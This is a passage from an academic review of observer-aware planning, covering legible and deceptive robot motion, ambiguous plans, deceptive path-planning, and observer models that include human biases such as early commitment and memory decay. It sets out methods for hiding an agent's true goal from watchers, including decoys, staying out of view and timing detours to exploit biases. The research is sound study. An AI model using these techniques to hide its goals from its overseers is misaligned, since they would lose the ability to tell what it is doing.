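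The viewpoint test removed the grey area and showed the dot from the side, at the 9° angle used above. The path planned for that view again scored slightly higher (196 responses, t(194) = 2.06, p = 0.04). If the two groups were about equal in size, the difference is roughly 0.3 standard deviations. Scores for both paths fell at the last stop, when the dot was coming down towards its goal, and several viewers wrote that it appeared to be changing goals. The dot's rise had looked like movement into the distance, so it seemed to be coming back as it descended.

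The difference was much larger with a simulated seven-joint arm. Across a side view (189 responses) and a three-quarter view (89 responses), people named the right goal 20% of the time when the planner had assumed an omniscient observer and 44% when it had planned for their view. The effect on the legibility score was clear (F(1, 274) = 43.17, p < 0.001). Measured by correct guesses, the regret from planning for the wrong viewpoint was therefore at least 24 percentage points.

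Both percentages are low. The paper's illustrations show two bottles, and if the arm study also used two, guessing would have been right half the time. In that case, the motion planned for an omniscient observer mostly led people to choose the wrong bottle, and the corrected motion raised their accuracy only to about chance. Nikolaidis and colleagues acknowledge that changing the arm's motion may not be enough for some viewpoints, and suggest moving the head and torso as well. They did not show people the reverse mismatch, a path lifted for the side view but seen from above.

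Real observers can also know more than this model allows. People judge depth from their surroundings, and they may guess where a hidden hand is from the angle of the arm's base or the noise of its motors. Legible motion suffers little if the observer knows more than the planner assumed. But Nikolaidis and colleagues also suggest using obstacles for deceptive motion, and an observer who can guess what the robot is doing behind an obstacle could work out its goal.

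### A set of possible states

The observer in Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019), in *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, has no probabilities at all. It receives a signal for each action, and different actions can produce the same signal. The table that assigns a signal to every action and resulting state is the sensor model. The observer knows this table, the possible actions and the candidate goals, but not which goal is the true one. It receives the signals once the agent has finished, and keeps every state that could have produced them:

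$$b_{i+1} = \{\, s' : s' = \Gamma(s,a) \text{ and } O(a,s') = o_{i+1} \text{ for some } s \in b_i \text{ and some action } a \,\}$$

In this formula, $b_i$ is the set of states still possible after $i$ signals, $\Gamma(s,a)$ is the state that action $a$ leads to from $s$, and $O(a,s')$ is the signal that $a$ produces when it leads to $s'$. A plan is *k-ambiguous* if it reaches the true goal and the states in the final set satisfy at least $k$ candidate goals between them. It is *j-legible* if those states satisfy at most $j$ candidate goals between them.

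Changing the order of two actions can hide information from an observer without changing the plan's cost. In one of the paper's examples, an observer knows the stock of a port but learns only that "something was loaded" or "more cargo arrived". If the port loads a sensitive crate first and then takes a delivery, the observer can work out which crate is on the ship. If the delivery comes first, the crate on the ship could be any of several.

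An earlier version of the paper, published under the same title by Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), gives plans for a four-block puzzle that are short enough to check by hand. At the start, B is on C, C is on A, A is on D, and D is on the table. The true goal is A on B, and the two decoy goals are B on C and D on C. The sensor reports the type of each move but not which block moved. The types are "unstack" (lifting a block off another), "pickup" (lifting one off the table), "stack" (placing one on another) and "putdown" (placing one on the table).

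The shortest plan takes six moves. The robot puts B on the table, then C, then lifts A off D and stacks it on B. An observer who knows the starting tower cannot tell where A ended up, but can tell that B and D are on the table, which rules out both decoys and leaves only one candidate goal.

To keep all three goals possible, the planner adds six moves. The robot picks up C and puts it down, picks up D and puts it down, then picks up C and stacks it on D. The observer sees only the type of each move, so it can't rule out that the last block lifted was B or D and that it ended up on C. The added moves make the plan 3-ambiguous and double its length.

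If the observer can also see which block is in the gripper, the extra moves reveal the goal. The observer sees the robot stack A on something and later lift C and D from the table with nothing on top of them. A must be on B, so the number of possible goals drops from three to one. When the planner was given a model of this more informative sensor, it produced a different twelve-move plan. D never leaves the table in that plan, so the observer can still rule out D on C, and two goals remain possible instead of the three requested.

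If the real sensor makes every distinction in the sensor model and some others, the observer's set can only shrink. A j-legible plan stays j-legible, but a k-ambiguous plan may fail completely. If the real sensor misses some of the model's distinctions and adds none, the set can only grow, so a k-ambiguous plan stays k-ambiguous but a j-legible plan may fail. If the real sensor and the model each make distinctions the other misses, either kind of plan may fail. For example, one might separate vertical from horizontal moves while the other separates north or east from south or west.

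When the observer is a person, the sensor model is partly a guess about what they will notice. In the 2018 paper's demonstration, a Fetch robot, which has wheels and one arm, adds either sugar or salt to a cup while a person watches. To hide the ingredient, the robot first asks the person to stir something, and the planner assumes that a person who is stirring will notice only that the robot picked up an ingredient. To reveal it, the robot asks the person to pass the sugar. The paper gives the plans and the signals they were supposed to produce, but it doesn't report what any observer believed.

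### What one chance in k means

Kulkarni and colleagues prove that even an observer with unlimited computing power will infer the true goal of a k-ambiguous plan with probability at most $1/k$. Their follow-up, *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2019), adds the condition that the goals must be equally probable, and shows that for a legible plan the probability is at least $1/j$. For the block puzzle the upper limit would be one third, but the observer with the sharper sensor is certain of the goal.

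An observer can assign different probabilities to three goals that are all still possible. For example, a Boltzmann observer might receive the twelve signals from the weaker sensor. Every explanation of them takes twelve moves. The shortest way to put A on B takes six moves, the shortest way to put D on C takes eight, and B on C takes none because B was already there. The explanations are therefore 6, 4 and 12 moves longer than necessary. With $\alpha = 1$ and the shortest-route shortcut, this observer assigns a probability of 0.88 to D on C, 0.12 to A on B and almost zero to B on C.

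That error happens to help an agent whose goal is A on B. But if the true goal were D on C, the same signals would still be 3-ambiguous, and this observer would be 88% sure of that goal.

The guarantee can still hold for the rate of correct guesses. To make the signals independent of the true goal, the 2019 planner picks one of the $k$ goals at random, finds signals for a plan that reaches it, and then looks for a plan to the real goal that emits the same signals. Our Boltzmann observer would answer D on C whichever goal was real, and would be right one time in three. The guarantee doesn't limit how strongly an observer believes the truth on a particular occasion, which is what a legibility score measures.

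The set-based model doesn't require anyone to choose $\alpha$, or the observer to have a view on what counts as efficient, but it produces longer plans. In tests with simulated observers on three standard planning domains, with five candidate goals each, 3-ambiguous plans were on average 21% to 28% longer than the shortest plans, and 2-legible plans were 15% to 29% longer. These averages exclude 25 of the 150 problems, which reached the twenty-minute time limit.

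### One path for friends and enemies

The follow-up paper gives the agent two observers, an ally and an adversary with different sensors. Two factories, A and B, hold two packages each, and a truck has to deliver a particular pair, which makes six possible goals. The ally can tell which factory a package came from, while the adversary sees only that the truck loaded something. If the order is for both packages at A, the ally can identify the goal and the adversary still has six possibilities. Kulkarni and colleagues score a plan by subtracting the ally's number of possible goals from the adversary's and dividing by the largest difference possible, which here gives (6 − 1)/5 = 1. An order for one package from each factory would leave the ally with four possibilities and score 0.4.

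The score is perfect only because the adversary lacks the ally's barcode database. With it, the adversary would also know the goal, and the score would fall from 1 to 0.

*From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* takes the same conflict from task planning to movement on a map. Each observer has a fixed field of view and a motive between −1 (hostile) and +1 (friendly). The planner, DUBIOUS, looks for a path with a high legibility score for friendly observers and a low one for hostile observers. It computes each score only from what that observer can see and weights it by the strength of the motive. DUBIOUS starts from a straight line and improves it by trying a hundred random variations at a time. Against a hostile observer, the path can either head for a decoy goal while in view or stay out of view.

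The table gives the legibility scores of some of the paths. A friendly observer's score should be high and a hostile one's low.

| Scene | Path | Friendly observer | Hostile observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One friendly observer | Straight line | 0.440 | |
| | Most legible to an omniscient observer | 0.333 | |
| | DUBIOUS | 0.452 | |
| One hostile observer | Straight line | | 0.440 |
| | DUBIOUS, decoy | | 0.266 |
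| | DUBIOUS, out of view | | 0 |
| Partly overlapping views | Straight line | 0.438 | 0.438 |
| | DUBIOUS, decoy | 0.539 | 0.294 |
| | DUBIOUS, out of hostile view | 0.540 | 0 |
| Friendly view (+1) inside a weakly hostile one (−0.25) | Straight line | 0.431 | 0.442 |
| | DUBIOUS, decoy | 0.390 | 0.400 |

In the first scene, planning for an omniscient observer was worse than not planning for an observer at all. The exaggerated path curved out of the friendly observer's field of view and scored 0.333, the same as if the observer had learned nothing about which of the three equally likely goals was the true one. DUBIOUS stayed in view but beat the straight line by only 0.012. To stay visible longer, it had to travel more toward the wrong goals.

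Every observer in this paper reasons by the 2013 formula. Two observers who start with the same priors and see the same movement must therefore reach the same belief, so a path can give them different beliefs only where one can see it and the other cannot. This is possible when their views partly overlap. When the friendly observer's view lies inside the hostile one's, the hostile observer sees everything the friendly one does, and DUBIOUS lowered both scores. It also did worse than the straight line on the paper's own objective (0.54 against 0.57, calculated from the scores in the table). DUBIOUS's search rewards belief in a decoy rather than maximising that objective directly.

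A decoy worked best when the goals lay in opposite directions and the agent could not avoid the hostile observer. The score fell from 0.676 for the straight line to 0.234 with the decoy, and for part of the route the observer was almost certain that the agent was heading for the decoy.

All these scores are beliefs computed from the formula, and no people took part. The paths also become more extreme the longer the optimiser runs. The DUBIOUS experiments stop the optimiser after 1,000 rounds, whereas Dragan and Srinivasa limited the path's cost.

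### What an unseen agent gives away

The table contains zeros because the paper, by convention, sets belief in the true goal to 0 when an observer never sees the agent. An observer who has seen nothing would more naturally keep the prior, which is one third if there are three goals. In the scene with one hostile observer, keeping out of view would then score 0.333, and the decoy path, at 0.266, would become the better way to hide the goal. The same would happen with partly overlapping views if that map also has three goals.

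An observer can learn from not seeing the agent, so even the prior may be the wrong answer. Take the earlier grid, with goal A to the left and goal B to the right, and let the observer see only the columns to the right of the start. Suppose the observer expects the agent to take one of the 252 shortest routes to its goal, all equally likely. An agent going to A never appears. An agent going to B stays out of sight for the first three steps only if all three go up, as in 21 of the 252 routes, or one in twelve. After three steps without a sighting, the observer's belief in A has risen from 0.5 to 12/13, or about 0.92.

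Staying out of view deceives the observer when the agent's goal is B, provided that the observer does not suspect the agent of avoiding the visible columns. It does not protect an agent whose goal is A.

*Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) extends the observer-aware Markov decision process, which Miura and Zilberstein introduced in 2021. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent chooses an action at each step, moves to a new state with some probability and collects a reward. In the observer-aware version, the reward can also depend on what an observer believes about the agent. The 2025 paper adds a sensor model, so the observer may receive only a partial or unreliable signal. The agent knows which signals the observer has received and can compute the resulting belief.

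The observer expects the agent to choose mostly efficient actions and updates its belief about the state, which includes the agent's goal:

$$B(s') \propto \sum_a O(o \mid a, s') \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, \pi(a \mid s)\, B(s)$$

Here $O(o \mid a, s')$ is the probability of the signal, $T$ is the probability of the move and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the observer gives to action $a$ in state $s$. "Nothing seen" also counts as a signal. The formula is a weighted version of the set-based update. Kulkarni and colleagues check whether some action could have led to $s'$ and produced the signal, while this formula adds up the probabilities of all such actions. If the observer gives every action a nonzero probability, the states with a belief above zero are exactly those in Kulkarni and colleagues' set.

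The resulting plans can look strange. In one maze with three goals, the observer sees only one row of cells until the agent reaches its goal. An agent heading for the left-hand goal goes to the leftmost visible cell and returns to it several times before continuing out of sight. Each time the agent disappears from that cell without appearing in the visible cell to its right, the observer has more reason to believe it is heading for the left-hand goal. On a fully visible grid with the standard formula, returning to the same cell would not have changed the observer's beliefs.

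The paper scores each plan by adding a small penalty for each move to a penalty for the observer's uncertainty, so values closer to zero are better. The agent scored −3.59 for the left-hand goal and −3.10 for the middle goal, compared with −4.12 and −3.56 for the best policy that ignored the observer. An agent that behaves exactly as the observer expects, including occasional wasted moves, did much worse, at −6.76 and −7.59.

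A person who saw a robot repeatedly go in and out of the same doorway might well conclude that it was lost. The legibility model doesn't allow for that conclusion. To plan behaviour that looks purposeful, the paper adds the possibility that the agent is moving at random to the observer model, and penalises the observer's belief in it. The agent then goes straight to a visible cell that fits all three goals and continues to its own goal without delay. This added possibility is close to the "neither goal" option that viewers chose for Dragan and Srinivasa's most exaggerated path, but here the planner uses it instead of legibility, not as a check on it.

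An error about the sensor can also make the planner choose the wrong route. In another maze, a short route on the left and a longer one on the right lead to the same goal, and the longer one has more visible cells. If the observer always notices an agent in a visible cell, the most legible plan takes the short route. If the observer notices it only half the time, the most legible plan takes the longer route, where the agent has more chances of being seen. A planner that wrongly assumed perfect attention in the second case would send the agent by the short route, whereas a wrong $\alpha$ on the open grid led to no regret.

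## Deceptive routes and observers who settle early

An agent can hide its goal even from an observer who sees every step, as long as the steps fit more than one goal. In *Deceptive Path-Planning*, Masters and Sardina (2017) imagine a convoy taking a VIP to one of five places while an enemy watches, ready to send an assassin once the destination is clear. The convoy must eventually arrive, so it can only delay discovery. Their planner looks for a route that keeps the enemy from identifying the destination until the convoy is as close to it as possible.

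### The last deceptive point

Masters and Sardina take two strategies from theorists of military deception. Simulation, or showing the false, means heading for a decoy goal. Dissimulation, or hiding the real, means keeping the true goal from standing out among the others. A step is deceptive if the observer then considers some other goal at least as probable as the true one, and truthful if the observer considers the true goal more probable than every other. A tie therefore counts as deceptive, although an observer choosing between two equally likely goals may still guess right.

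The last deceptive point is the last place on a route where the agent deceives the observer. After that point, the observer considers the true goal the most probable until the agent arrives. Masters and Sardina want this point to be near the goal, measured by the remaining path cost rather than the number of steps already taken. If they counted steps, a convoy could improve its score by circling a decoy for an hour, which would fool the enemy for longer but bring the convoy no closer to its goal.

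On the grid with goals A and B, suppose the agent's goal is A. If it walks five steps up and then five left, the two goals stay equally probable as far as (0,5), and the next step reveals A. Another agent could walk five steps right and five up to B, then go left along the top row to A. The observer favours B for 14 steps, at times with a probability above 0.9999, but this agent also reveals its goal on the step after (0,5). The two routes therefore have the same last deceptive point, though the first takes 10 steps and the second 20. This measure doesn't reflect how wrong the observer was along the way.

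### Where deception has to end

Both agents reveal their goal at the same place because this observer, the standard one, judges by position and ignores how the agent got there. A planner can therefore work out in advance the region around each goal where that goal is the most probable. The path cost from the true goal to the nearest point on its region's boundary limits how close a route can get to that goal while remaining deceptive.

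Let $a$ be the cheapest cost from the start to the true goal, $b$ the cheapest cost from the start to the decoy, and $c$ the cheapest cost between the two goals. Somewhere on the cheapest path between the goals, belief tips from one to the other. Call the cost from that point to the true goal $R$, which leaves $c - R$ to the decoy. With equal priors, the observer is undecided when the agent has made equal progress towards both goals:

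$$a - R = b - (c - R)$$

Solving for $R$ gives

$$R = \frac{c + a - b}{2}$$

Masters and Sardina call this the radius of maximum probability. Inside it, no detour can make the decoy look as likely as the true goal, at least where distances are the same in both directions. An agent at a distance $d$ from the true goal is at least $c - d$ from the decoy, so its progress towards the decoy is at most $b - c + d$. When $d$ is smaller than $R$, this is less than its progress towards the true goal. With several decoys, the planner uses the one that gives the smallest radius.

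On the grid, $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all 10, so the radius is 5. If the decoy lies directly beyond the true goal on the same road, then $b = a + c$ and the radius is zero, so the convoy can deceive the enemy until the moment it stops. If the decoy lies on the way to the true goal, the deception ends as soon as the convoy passes it.

The efficiency parameter $\alpha$ doesn't appear in the formula because it has no effect on which goal is most probable. Unequal priors move the boundary. An observer with $\alpha = 1$ who initially gave B a probability of 0.88 would stay deceived until the agent was four steps from A.

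Masters and Sardina tested their strategies on 50 problems set on video-game maps, adding three extra candidate goals at random to each. Besides the shortest route and a route via the decoy, they tried three routes through the point where the observer starts to favour the true goal. One went there directly, another leaned towards the decoy wherever there was a choice, and a third avoided every cell where the observer would think the true goal most likely. The table gives the share of routes that were deceptive at various stages from the start to the radius.

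| Route | Mean cost | 10% of the way | 50% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 215.9 | 78% | 40% | 12% |
| Via the decoy | 375.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Directly to the tipping point | 245.2 | 92% | 76% | 74% |
| To the tipping point, favouring the decoy | 245.6 | 90% | 72% | 70% |
| To the tipping point, avoiding truthful cells | 248.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Deceiving the observer all the way to the radius does not require a long detour. It raised the path cost 15% above the minimum when the agent avoided truthful cells, compared with 74% when it went via the decoy.

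These percentages come from a goal-recognition formula, not from human observers. Masters and Sardina expected a person to react differently to the route via the decoy, because an agent that reaches a place and keeps going shows that it was not heading there. The formula cannot take this into account. On the grid, one step after the agent has left B on its way to A, the probability of B under the standard observer model is still above 0.999.

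Researchers have nonetheless kept using the radius. *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour* (Masters, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) uses it to decide when a deceptive agent should stop making detours to random places. *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning* (Price, Pereira and colleagues, 2023) develops different methods for planning problems other than finding a path, and rates a plan by how much deception it achieves relative to its cost.

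### Exaggerating, switching and staying in the middle

In *Deceptive robot motion*, Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015) first asked six volunteers and a professional animator to draw paths that would hide which goal a simple disc-shaped robot was heading for. The volunteers exaggerated the motion towards the wrong goal in 67% of cases. They switched back and forth in 14%, kept the motion ambiguous in about 5%, and sent the robot to the wrong goal without exaggerating in 7%.

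Dragan and colleagues turned the first three strategies into objectives for the kind of optimiser they had used for legible motion. With $G^*$ again as the true goal, write $G_D$ for the decoy and $P_t(G)$ for the observer's belief in $G$ at time $t$. To exaggerate, the planner maximises belief in the decoy:

$$\max_\xi \int P_t(G_D)\, dt$$

To switch, it maximises belief in a goal $\sigma(t)$ that changes on a schedule, from the decoy in the first quarter of the motion to the true goal in the second, and then the same again:

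$$\max_\xi \int P_t(\sigma(t))\, dt$$

To stay ambiguous, it keeps the two beliefs as close together as possible:

$$\min_\xi \int \left| P_t(G^*) - P_t(G_D) \right| dt$$

All three give every moment the same weight, whereas the legibility score gives early moments more. With only two goals, the exaggerating path also minimises belief in the true goal, so the model predicts that this path will deceive best.

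To test this, Dragan and colleagues recruited 360 people online and analysed the answers of 313. Each person saw one of the three paths, cut off at one of six points, then named the goal and rated their confidence. The strategies differed strongly in how well they deceived people (F(2, 310) = 77.98, p < 0.0001). Exaggeration deceived the most people, followed by ambiguity and then switching, and each difference was significant. The share of correct answers changed roughly as the model predicted, falling along the exaggerating path, going up and down along the switching path, and staying nearer to one half along the ambiguous path.

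The observer model was therefore good enough to pick the best of these strategies for a single encounter, though exaggeration lost its advantage when the robot had to deceive the same people repeatedly. The model was less accurate about how many people each strategy would deceive. Exaggeration and ambiguity deceived more people than predicted, and switching deceived fewer, perhaps because of where the videos stopped.

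### What the viewers went by

The ambiguous path ran straight up the middle. Many viewers were rightly unsure of the goal, but a surprisingly large number were very confident that the robot was "clearly" heading for one goal or the other. The standard observer cannot reach that conclusion, because the two excess costs are equal on the midline, so with equal priors its belief is 0.5 for any value of $\alpha$. Some viewers may have favoured one side from the start, or read a great deal into a tiny deviation they thought they saw. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

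An average can hide this kind of error. If half the viewers are certain of the left goal and half are certain of the right, the share of correct answers is 0.5, as predicted, even though no viewer holds the predicted belief. This matters to the convoy because an undecided enemy may wait, while a confident one sends the assassin at once and has an even chance of choosing the correct place.

Some viewers of the switching path said they chose by the robot's last movement, and others by the side where it had spent more time. The standard observer uses neither cue. For example, two short walks on the grid both end one column to the left of the start, so the standard observer with $\alpha = 1$ gives A a probability of 0.88 after each.

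| Walk | Standard observer | Viewer who goes by the last movement | Viewer who goes by time on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, up, up, left, left | A | A | B |
| Left, left, up, right | A | B | A |

A viewer who goes by the last movement ignores nearly all of the agent's progress, while one who counts time uses the history that cancels out of the standard formula. A planner could not correct for both by adjusting $\alpha$, because the two viewers infer different goals from the same walk. Dragan and colleagues report these rules from viewers' comments and do not say how many people used each one.

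An earlier experiment in the same paper, with 234 people, also suggests that recent movement can outweigh position. On the animator's path, the robot first moved sideways until it was lined up with the wrong goal. The 2013 formula treats sideways displacement as the evidence for a goal, so belief in the wrong goal should have been high at that point. Viewers tended to choose the true goal instead, and explained that the robot seemed to be veering back towards it.

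One volunteer's path in that experiment made the robot hover around the wrong goal before moving on. It fooled people for longer than the optimiser's smooth path, which no longer fooled 65% of viewers by the last of three stopping points. Viewers may have committed to the wrong goal while the robot hovered. But the robot was in a different place on each path when the videos stopped, so position alone could explain some of the difference.

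When Dragan and colleagues repeated the test with a real robot arm and 120 people, some viewers explained away movements that did not fit their answer. One thought that the robot was "just trying to get the correct angle and hand opening". The standard formula counts every movement as progress towards some goal or away from it, so it cannot account for viewers who dismiss a movement as preparation. It also leaves out pauses, although in an experiment in *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference* (2024), the time an agent spent thinking before key steps affected people's confidence about its goal.

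### Evidence that people commit early

Each viewer in the deception experiments saw only one clip, so the results cannot show whether a first guess affected later ones. Testing this requires an experiment that follows the same person through a sequence of evidence.

In *Online Goal Recognition through Mirroring*, Vered, Kaminka and Biham (2016) asked people to rank the possible goals after each new observation and rule out any that no longer seemed possible. In one task, 20 people watched hand-drawn polygons appear one edge at a time and had to recognise the shape, from triangle to octagon. They often settled on a triangle after seeing a single edge, when all six shapes were still equally possible. This made them better than the researchers' program at recognising triangles, but led them to rule out the correct answer early for other shapes.

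In the other task, 19 people followed an object moving through a 3D space towards one of six goals. They repeatedly ignored two of the goals, one hanging in mid-air and the other on a different floor, even though all six were shown throughout. Detours that passed close to other goals generally harmed people's rankings more than the program's.

These results are direct evidence that people commit too early. They do not show anchoring, which would require people to give the early evidence more weight than the later evidence. Someone who simply expected triangles would also have chosen a triangle after one edge.

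*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence of anchoring. In its experiment, 100 people watched an agent stack lettered blocks and guessed which English word it was spelling. The blocks in each puzzle could spell between 145 and 807 words, far too many to consider one by one. At each pause, people could add or remove guesses. Some of the 16 puzzles were "garden paths", in which the first moves suggested one word but were actually preparation for spelling another.

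Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared people's guesses with three models, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1. A full Bayesian observer that considered every possible word scored 0.31. A program that just completed the letters already stacked scored between 0.30 and 0.32. The best model combined the two methods. After each move, it generated a few words that would complete the visible letters, checked whether somebody spelling each word would have moved the blocks that way, and dropped the poor candidates. It scored between 0.33 and 0.36, and did best when it kept only two candidates. The margins between models are small, and all three scored well below 0.44, the overlap between one half of the participants and the other.

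On garden paths, people's wrong guesses tended to persist, even though people could replay the animation from the beginning and did not have to rely on memory. In one puzzle, "atom" and "custom" still had a lot of support after eight moves, both among people and in the model that could keep only two guesses. When the model could keep more guesses, it mostly avoided this mistake. So a wrong guess can persist even if observers weigh all the evidence correctly, because the right word is not among the guesses they kept.

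The experiment may understate how much people cling to a guess. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues excluded 175 of the 800 sets of responses because the participant either never changed a guess or added new guesses without removing any, which they took as a failure to follow instructions. Some of it probably was, but a person attached to an early guess would have behaved the same way.

The viewers in the 2009 maze experiment, by contrast, switched goals faster than the standard model did, possibly because the maze had three marked goals. Switching meant choosing another letter on the screen, whereas the word puzzles required people to think of a new word. That can't be the whole explanation, because Vered and colleagues also displayed all the goals and people still ruled some out too soon.

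### Extended goal recognition

Masters, Kirley and Smith (2021), in *Extended Goal Recognition*, built an observer model that includes such failings. It is designed to predict what a fallible person will believe, so that a deceptive planner can use the prediction, whereas most goal-recognition programs are designed to find the true goal. The model adds confirmation bias, selective attention and memory decay to the standard observer.

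Confirmation bias enters through the formula for updating beliefs. After observation $t$, the observer's belief is

$$P_t(G) \propto P_{t-1}(G)\, e^{-\kappa_t \Delta_G(t)}$$

Here $\Delta_G(t)$ is the excess cost of $G$ for the whole path the observer remembers, and $\kappa_t$ is a confidence between 0 and 1 that replaces $1/\alpha$. Confidence is 1 when the agent has just moved efficiently towards the goal the observer already favoured, and drops sharply when it has not. On the grid, a single step away from the favoured goal gives a confidence of $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14. The observer therefore gives evidence against its belief much less weight than evidence for it.

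In the paper's main example, an agent zigzags between goals 3 and 1 before arriving at goal 2. The standard observer's most likely goal changes with nearly every turn and ends as goal 2, with a probability of 0.49. That probability is low because the example assumes an observer who expects a lot of inefficiency. With $\alpha = 1$ it would be 0.99. The extended observer settles on goal 3 early and still gives it a probability of 0.955 after the agent has reached goal 2. The arrival has little effect on this estimate because confidence at that last observation is only 0.0079.

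Using $P_{t-1}$ as the prior departs from Bayes' rule, although Masters and colleagues present it as a more careful treatment of priors. An old belief can serve as the new prior only if the observer combines it with evidence it doesn't already reflect. In this formula, $\Delta_G(t)$ covers the entire path again, including the steps that had already shaped $P_{t-1}$. The first step of a ten-step walk therefore counts ten times, the second nine times, and the last once. A Bayesian who updated after every step using only the new evidence would end up with the same belief as the standard observer. The repeated counting may still be useful as a description of people who give early evidence too much weight, but that use needs support from experiments because Bayes' rule doesn't justify it.

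To model selective attention, Masters and colleagues let several events happen at once and have the observer store only one. The observer picks the event that stands out most and best fits an efficient plan for some known goal. In their example, an agent heads to goal 2 while a decoy sequence of events leads towards goal 3. The observer stores only the decoy events and ends with a belief of 0.985 in goal 3.

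Stored observations also fade. At each step the model reduces each observation's strength by a fixed factor, and drops the observation once its strength falls below a threshold. If the observer forgets the start, it measures progress from the first position it remembers. Suppose the agent on the grid walks four steps right and then two left. A standard observer with $\alpha = 1$ compares the agent's position with the true start and gives B a probability of 0.98. An observer who remembers only the last two steps thinks that the agent started in column 4 and has only walked left, and gives A a probability of 0.98. Forgetting would therefore produce the same judgments as going by the latest movement.

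Masters and colleagues calculated these examples but did not test them on people. They cite Vered and colleagues as evidence that people commit too soon and then persist despite contrary evidence, but that study reported only the early commitment. The rest of the support comes from other fields. The three failings are well established in psychology, but Masters and colleagues acknowledge that there is less agreement about how to calculate the effects.

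In a companion article with the same main title, Masters, Smith and Kirley (2021) draw on research into stage magic. Spectators miss events outside their focus of attention and overlook large changes after a brief interruption. A magician can also "remind" a spectator that she chose a card freely from a shuffled pack, when the shuffling came after the choice. These findings are good evidence that people can be wrong about events in plain sight, even when they expect a trick. But a planner can't use them to estimate how quickly someone watching a robot for ten seconds forgets where it started, or how much more weight they give to the first step than to the sixth.

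### When to make the detour

Those weights determine when a deceptive agent should mislead. Suppose the agent on the grid is going to A and is allowed one step to the right, which it has to make up for later. It can take that step at the beginning or just before it turns left along the top row.

With $\alpha = 1$, the standard observer's log-odds for A over B are twice the net number of columns the agent has moved left. A second observer uses the extended formula with confidence fixed at 1, which isolates the effect of counting early steps repeatedly. Its log-odds after each step are the sum of all the standard log-odds so far. A third observer remembers only the last two steps and has no lasting beliefs. The table shows how many steps remain when the agent reaches its last deceptive point.

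| Route to A | Total steps | Standard observer | Overweights early steps | Remembers two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up 5, left 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Right 1, up 5, left 6 | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Up 5, right 1, left 6 | 12 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The observer who overweights early steps adds up the standard log-odds after each step. If the agent steps right at once, the standard log-odds are −2 after that step and stay there during the five steps up, so the observer's total falls to −12. The steps left then add 0, 2, 4 and 6, which brings the total back to zero only when the agent is at (−3,5), two steps from A. If the agent climbs first and then steps right, the total never falls below −2 and returns to zero by (−1,5).

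With the standard observer, the timing of the detour makes no difference, and the detour doesn't bring the last deceptive point any closer to A. A planner that assumed this observer would choose the ten-step route. If the real observer overweighted early steps, the last deceptive point would still be five steps from A, exactly as predicted. But two extra steps could have kept the deception going until the agent was two steps from its goal. Measured by the distance left to travel after the deception ends, the regret is three steps. The five-step radius therefore depends on the assumed observer as much as on the map.

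The opposite mistake also leads to a worse route. A planner that expected early steps to dominate would immediately send the agent to the right. An observer with a two-step memory would have forgotten the detour by the time the agent turned left, and would recognise A from the first step in that direction. The last deceptive point would then be six steps from A instead of the two the planner predicted, and the agent would have done better by taking the shorter route.

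The same arithmetic applies to an agent that wants to be understood. If its first step has to be to the right to avoid an obstacle, an observer who overweights early steps will misread it until it is two steps from A. The agent should delay the sidestep if it can when facing that observer, but sidestep early when the observer has a short memory.

Adding the confidence rule makes the extended observer much slower to revise its prediction. After one step to the right and five up, it strongly favours B, and each step to the left then gets only 0.14 of its usual weight. When the agent arrives at A, the observer still gives B a probability above 0.99. A planner that relied on this prediction would treat a single sidestep as enough to hide the agent's goal for the whole journey. The maze viewers of 2009, however, changed their minds after one clear step in a new direction.

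## Deceptive policies and the efficiency an observer expects

How large a detour a deceptive agent should take depends on how much inefficiency the observer expects. Savas and colleagues built a planner with an explicit setting for that expectation, $\alpha$, alongside the observer's priors and cost function. They assume all three are known. The planner handles settings where actions have uncertain outcomes, such as driving through unpredictable traffic, so it produces a policy instead of a fixed path. A policy gives the probability of each action in every state the agent might reach.

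### Expecting the most random behaviour

This observer follows the principle of maximum entropy: of all the behaviour that fits what you know about an agent, expect the most random. The observer supposes only that the agent wants to reach some goal $G$ and prefers not to waste effort. For each candidate goal, it expects the policy that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[(c_0 - \alpha H_0) + \gamma_o\,(c_1 - \alpha H_1) + \gamma_o^2\,(c_2 - \alpha H_2) + \cdots\Big]$$

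among the policies that reach $G$ with the highest possible probability. Here $c_k$ is the cost of step $k$, counting from 0, and $H_k$ is the entropy of the agent's choice at that step, which is largest when the agent is equally likely to take any available action. The discount $\gamma_o$, just below 1, keeps the sum finite. The efficiency parameter $\alpha$ sets how much cost the observer expects the agent to trade for randomness.

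The solution uses a soft version of the cheapest cost to the goal:

$$W_G(s) = -\alpha \log \sum_a \exp\left(-\frac{c(s,a) + \gamma_o \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, W_G(s')}{\alpha}\right)$$

Here $c(s,a)$ is the cost of action $a$ in state $s$, and $P(s,a,s')$ is the probability that the action leads to $s'$. When $\alpha$ is small, the soft cost $W_G$ is close to the lowest cost $V_G$. As $\alpha$ grows, $W_G$ falls further below $V_G$, and having more routes lowers it further. The earlier grid has 252 shortest routes to each goal, and counting only those puts $W_G$ $5.5\alpha$ below $V_G$. For each goal, the planner starts from a rough guess and applies the formula repeatedly until the values settle.

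The observer expects an action with probability $\exp((W_G(s) - c - W_G(s'))/\alpha)$, if moves always succeed and the discount is negligible. Multiplying these probabilities along a path gives the probability of the path. The soft cost of every state in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain:

$$P(\xi \mid G) \approx \exp\left(-\frac{C(\xi) + W_G(Q) - W_G(S)}{\alpha}\right)$$

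This is the standard formula with $W$ in place of $V$, so the cost already spent cancels as before.

### From beliefs to a policy

To make the agent exaggerate, the planner charges it for each state it visits on the way to its true goal $G^*$:

$$f(s) = 1 + P(G^* \mid S, s) - \max_{G \neq G^*} P(G \mid S, s)$$

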